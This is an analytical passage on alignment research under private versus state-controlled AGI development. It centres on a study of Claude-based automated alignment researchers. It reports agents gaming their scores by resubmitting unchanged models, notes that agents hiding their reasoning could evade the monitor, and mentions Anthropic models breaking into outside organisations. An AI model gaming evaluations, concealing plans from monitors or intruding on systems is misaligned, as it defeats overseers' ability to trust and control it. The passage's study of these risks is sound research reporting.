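Rivals can share some findings without merging. In September an OpenAI executive, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, but he gave no details (InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026)). Lawyers have warned that coordination between the big laboratories could break antitrust law if it restricted what they produce. Amodei wants the government to consider an exemption, but Lehane thinks the companies do not need one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals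 found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman also said OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption. Telling a rival about a fault seems legally safer than agreeing with that rival to delay a product.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objects that the leading companies could use joint safety standards to protect their position. An exemption that required them to publish what they shared with each other would partly address his objection and also help outside researchers.

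### Anthropic's automated researchers

The number of qualified people may matter less if AI systems can do alignment research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and helping users with harmful requests. Two of the three work at Anthropic or belong to its fellowship programme, and the third is at the University of California, Berkeley.

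For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and applied it to a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents posted their findings on a shared forum before trying again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions for training. The program also rejected any method that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

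The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method had closed. If a model gave honest answers 40 percent of the time before training and 85 percent afterwards, the method had closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75 percent of the gap. The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on one test and 10 percent on another would score 30 percent, whereas an ordinary average would give 50 percent.

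The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85 percent of the gap and the average human proposal closed 20 percent, according to Anthropic's summary. The agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. The people also could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

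The difference in cost may matter more than whether the agents or the human researchers did better. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chip it uses for training, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. One of the human researchers cost $1,200 for eight hours.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This result is more relevant to AGI, because developers may one day rely on trusted models to align stronger ones. But the 65 percent probably overstates how well Sonnet 5's method works, because it spent those 60 hours improving its score on the same kind of audit that produced the figure.

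### What automated research can miss

The agents need a test to improve on, so they cannot fix a fault that nobody knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements would last through further training on other tasks. Anthropic first published the report under a title describing automated researchers as able to "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The later title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

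After its models broke into outside organisations, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for that behaviour. Automated researchers could now try to improve on those tests, but they would have been little help before the break-ins.

Some agents also cheated. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, most of them for resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Only one of the flagged attempts reached the top three for its fault. The agents often revealed their plans in their written reasoning, so an agent that hid its plans better might have escaped notice.

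Even honest agents could make mistakes that nobody notices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that important parts of alignment research have no clear measure of success, which makes mistakes hard to spot. If neither the agents nor the people checking them noticed a systematic error, the developer would be confident that an unsafe model was safe. A single project might be particularly vulnerable if all its agents were copies of one model, since they would probably make the same mistakes. Several developers with different models might catch more of each other's errors if they shared their work.

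### How automation changes the comparison

If automated research keeps improving, the clearance rules would do less damage. A state project that lost a third of its alignment researchers could run thousands of agents instead, and the government could afford the chips. Access to models would matter more. Anthropic has published the software for its experiment, so a university could repeat most of the work with public models and a modest budget, but only Anthropic could have run the test on the early version of Opus 4.8. If the best automated researchers were secret, outsiders would fall further behind the developers whose work they were trying to check.

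Automation would also weaken employees' power to object, whether AGI development is private or state-controlled. In 2018, Google's managers had to consider thousands of employee signatures. A laboratory with 50 people and 50,000 agents would face far less pressure from its staff, unless the law effectively protected those 50 people and gave them someone outside the laboratory to report concerns to. Most of this automation may still be ahead, since research carried out by AI systems used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research computing in the week of its July estimate.

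One experiment offers slight evidence about the relative value of sharing and publication. When Chen and colleagues removed the AI agents' shared forum, the agents' score on reducing flattery fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. When they removed the initial review of published research, the score fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. A merged project would have something like the forum, but classification would gradually reduce the flow of new published research. Each result comes from a single run with AI agents on a small model, so it is barely evidence about human institutions.

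State control would harm alignment research mostly through classification and help it mostly by combining teams and chips. A government could try to reduce the harm by keeping the weights secret and the alignment research open. The table assumes that the government would not do this, and that light regulation would let companies divide their resources as they do now.

| Condition | Private developers | Classified national project | Evidence | Conjecture |
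|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Better: they can hire foreigners, and staff who disagree can move to a rival | Fewer people, but all on one model | Researchers' origins, clearance times, resignations | How many the project would exclude, and who would join |
| Computing power | Weak: safety gets a small share, which managers can change | Possibly better, if Congress fixed a share and officials kept to it | OpenAI's broken promise, one week at Anthropic | Whether a legal quota would last |
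| Access to strong models | Better for released models, poor for internal ones | Good for cleared staff, very poor for everybody else | How access works now | How much the government would classify |
| Exchange of findings | Published methods spread widely, but rivals hold some back | Better inside the project, much worse outside it | The spread of preference training | Whether gains inside would outweigh losses outside |
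| Automated research | Outsiders can repeat some of it, and different models may catch different errors | More chips, but perhaps the same errors in every agent | Results on ten measurable faults | Whether it works on faults that nobody can yet measure |
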